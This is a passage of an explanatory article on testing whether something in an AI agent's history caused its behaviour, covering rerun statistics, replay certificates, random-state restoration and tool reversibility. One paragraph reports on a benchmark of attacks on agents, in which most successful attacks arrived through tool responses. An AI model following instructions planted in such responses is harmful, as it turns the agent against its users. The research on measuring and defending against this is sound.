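Suppose an engineer suspects that a stored memory makes refunds more likely. The agent issues refunds in 18 of 20 runs with the memory and 16 of 20 without it. The difference is 0.10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.32, so the memory may have had no effect or made refunds less likely. If the agent instead issues refunds in 180 of 200 runs with the memory and 160 of 200 without it, the difference is the same but the interval narrows to between 0.03 and 0.17. The engineer can then be fairly confident that the memory made refunds more likely, but the effect could be as small as 0.03.

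Testing each of 20 pieces this way takes 4,200 runs, including 200 with the original context, compared with 21 scoring passes for leave-one-out. At the 5% level, about one in 20 irrelevant pieces will also look significant by chance, and reducing these false positives requires a stricter threshold and therefore more runs. The variation between runs comes from the agent's own behaviour, so unlike ContextCite's sampling noise, it would remain even if the engineer tested every possible deletion.

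### A measured replay rate

More runs don't help if they start from the wrong state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, researchers at Salesforce, argue that anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour should test this by running the agent. The experimenter saves the agent and its environment partway through a run, changes only the history, and lets the agent continue. The experimenter also reports a replay certificate, the measured rate at which unchanged restored copies behave like the original. They found no such rate reported for Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow or the other methods they reviewed.

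One of the paper's analyses shows how finished logs can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks came through responses from services the agent used, but such responses also carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how often the benchmark's designers placed attacks in these responses, and doesn't show that they are especially dangerous.

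Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested replay on 24 saved states from a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script, not a language model, chose every action. They restored each state five times and compared the copies with a live run. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

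The copies differed from the live run because the saved state didn't record the run's position in the stream of computer-generated random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Each copy restarted the stream from the same point, so all five had the same failures, while the live run had different ones. Comparing the copies only with one another would therefore have made replay look perfect. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states.

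The final grade never changed in these runs because the script retried failed calls until they worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a replay can go wrong unnoticed, but it doesn't show how often this would change a language model's decisions or an attribution score.

Exact replay may be impossible for commercial models. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated identical requests to a model hosted by another company, using the same seed, the outputs differed in all four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. For hosted models, their standard allows a statistical check instead. Restored and live runs must give similar results over many repeats, within a margin set in advance.

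Even with a perfect restoration, the experimenter must choose what to hold fixed. Suppose an agent misread an order and changed the customer's address as a result. If the experimenter corrects the history but keeps the saved database, the agent reads a history without the mistake while the database still contains the wrong address, a combination that could never have occurred in a real run. To measure the mistake's full effect, the experimenter has to restart from before it happened.

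### What a rerun can't undo

A question about a single call requires much less. An engineer can edit the recorded context and have the model choose its next call 200 times without executing any of the calls, which transfers no money and leaves no database to restore. This requires only the full text, the tool definitions, and the same model version and settings. Doing another 200 runs with the unedited context also partly checks the replay. If the recorded call hardly ever appears in them, either it was a rare choice or something is missing from the reconstruction.

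Following the agent to an outcome is harder because its calls have to return something. Recorded results cover only the calls that the agent originally made, and in the small test with a hosted model, 52 of 56 regenerated calls had left the recorded path. Mocked tools can supply the missing results, but the conclusion then depends on how realistic they are. People are harder to replay than tools. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) applies the same approach to ordinary conversations and keeps the user's recorded messages, although a real user might have answered a different reply differently.

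Using the real tools raises the problem of undoing their effects. Software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the outside world (*Revisable by Design*, 2026). In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 agent tools by how far their effects can be reversed. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 (57%) were labelled irreversible. The labels are drafts. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 stayed the same, 67 changed to less reversible and six to more reversible. Restoring a saved copy can also erase work that someone else has done since the copy was made.

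Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed standard is reasonable for an agent in a test environment, especially when someone will redesign the system or assign blame based on the result. For an agent that moves real money, an engineer can usually test only the next call, and should limit the claim to that call. Attribution scores can reduce the number of runs by narrowing down which parts of the context to test. Rerunning the original context and four edited versions, 200 times each, takes 1,000 runs instead of 4,200. One of the edited versions should delete suspected duplicates together, because leave-one-out can miss them.
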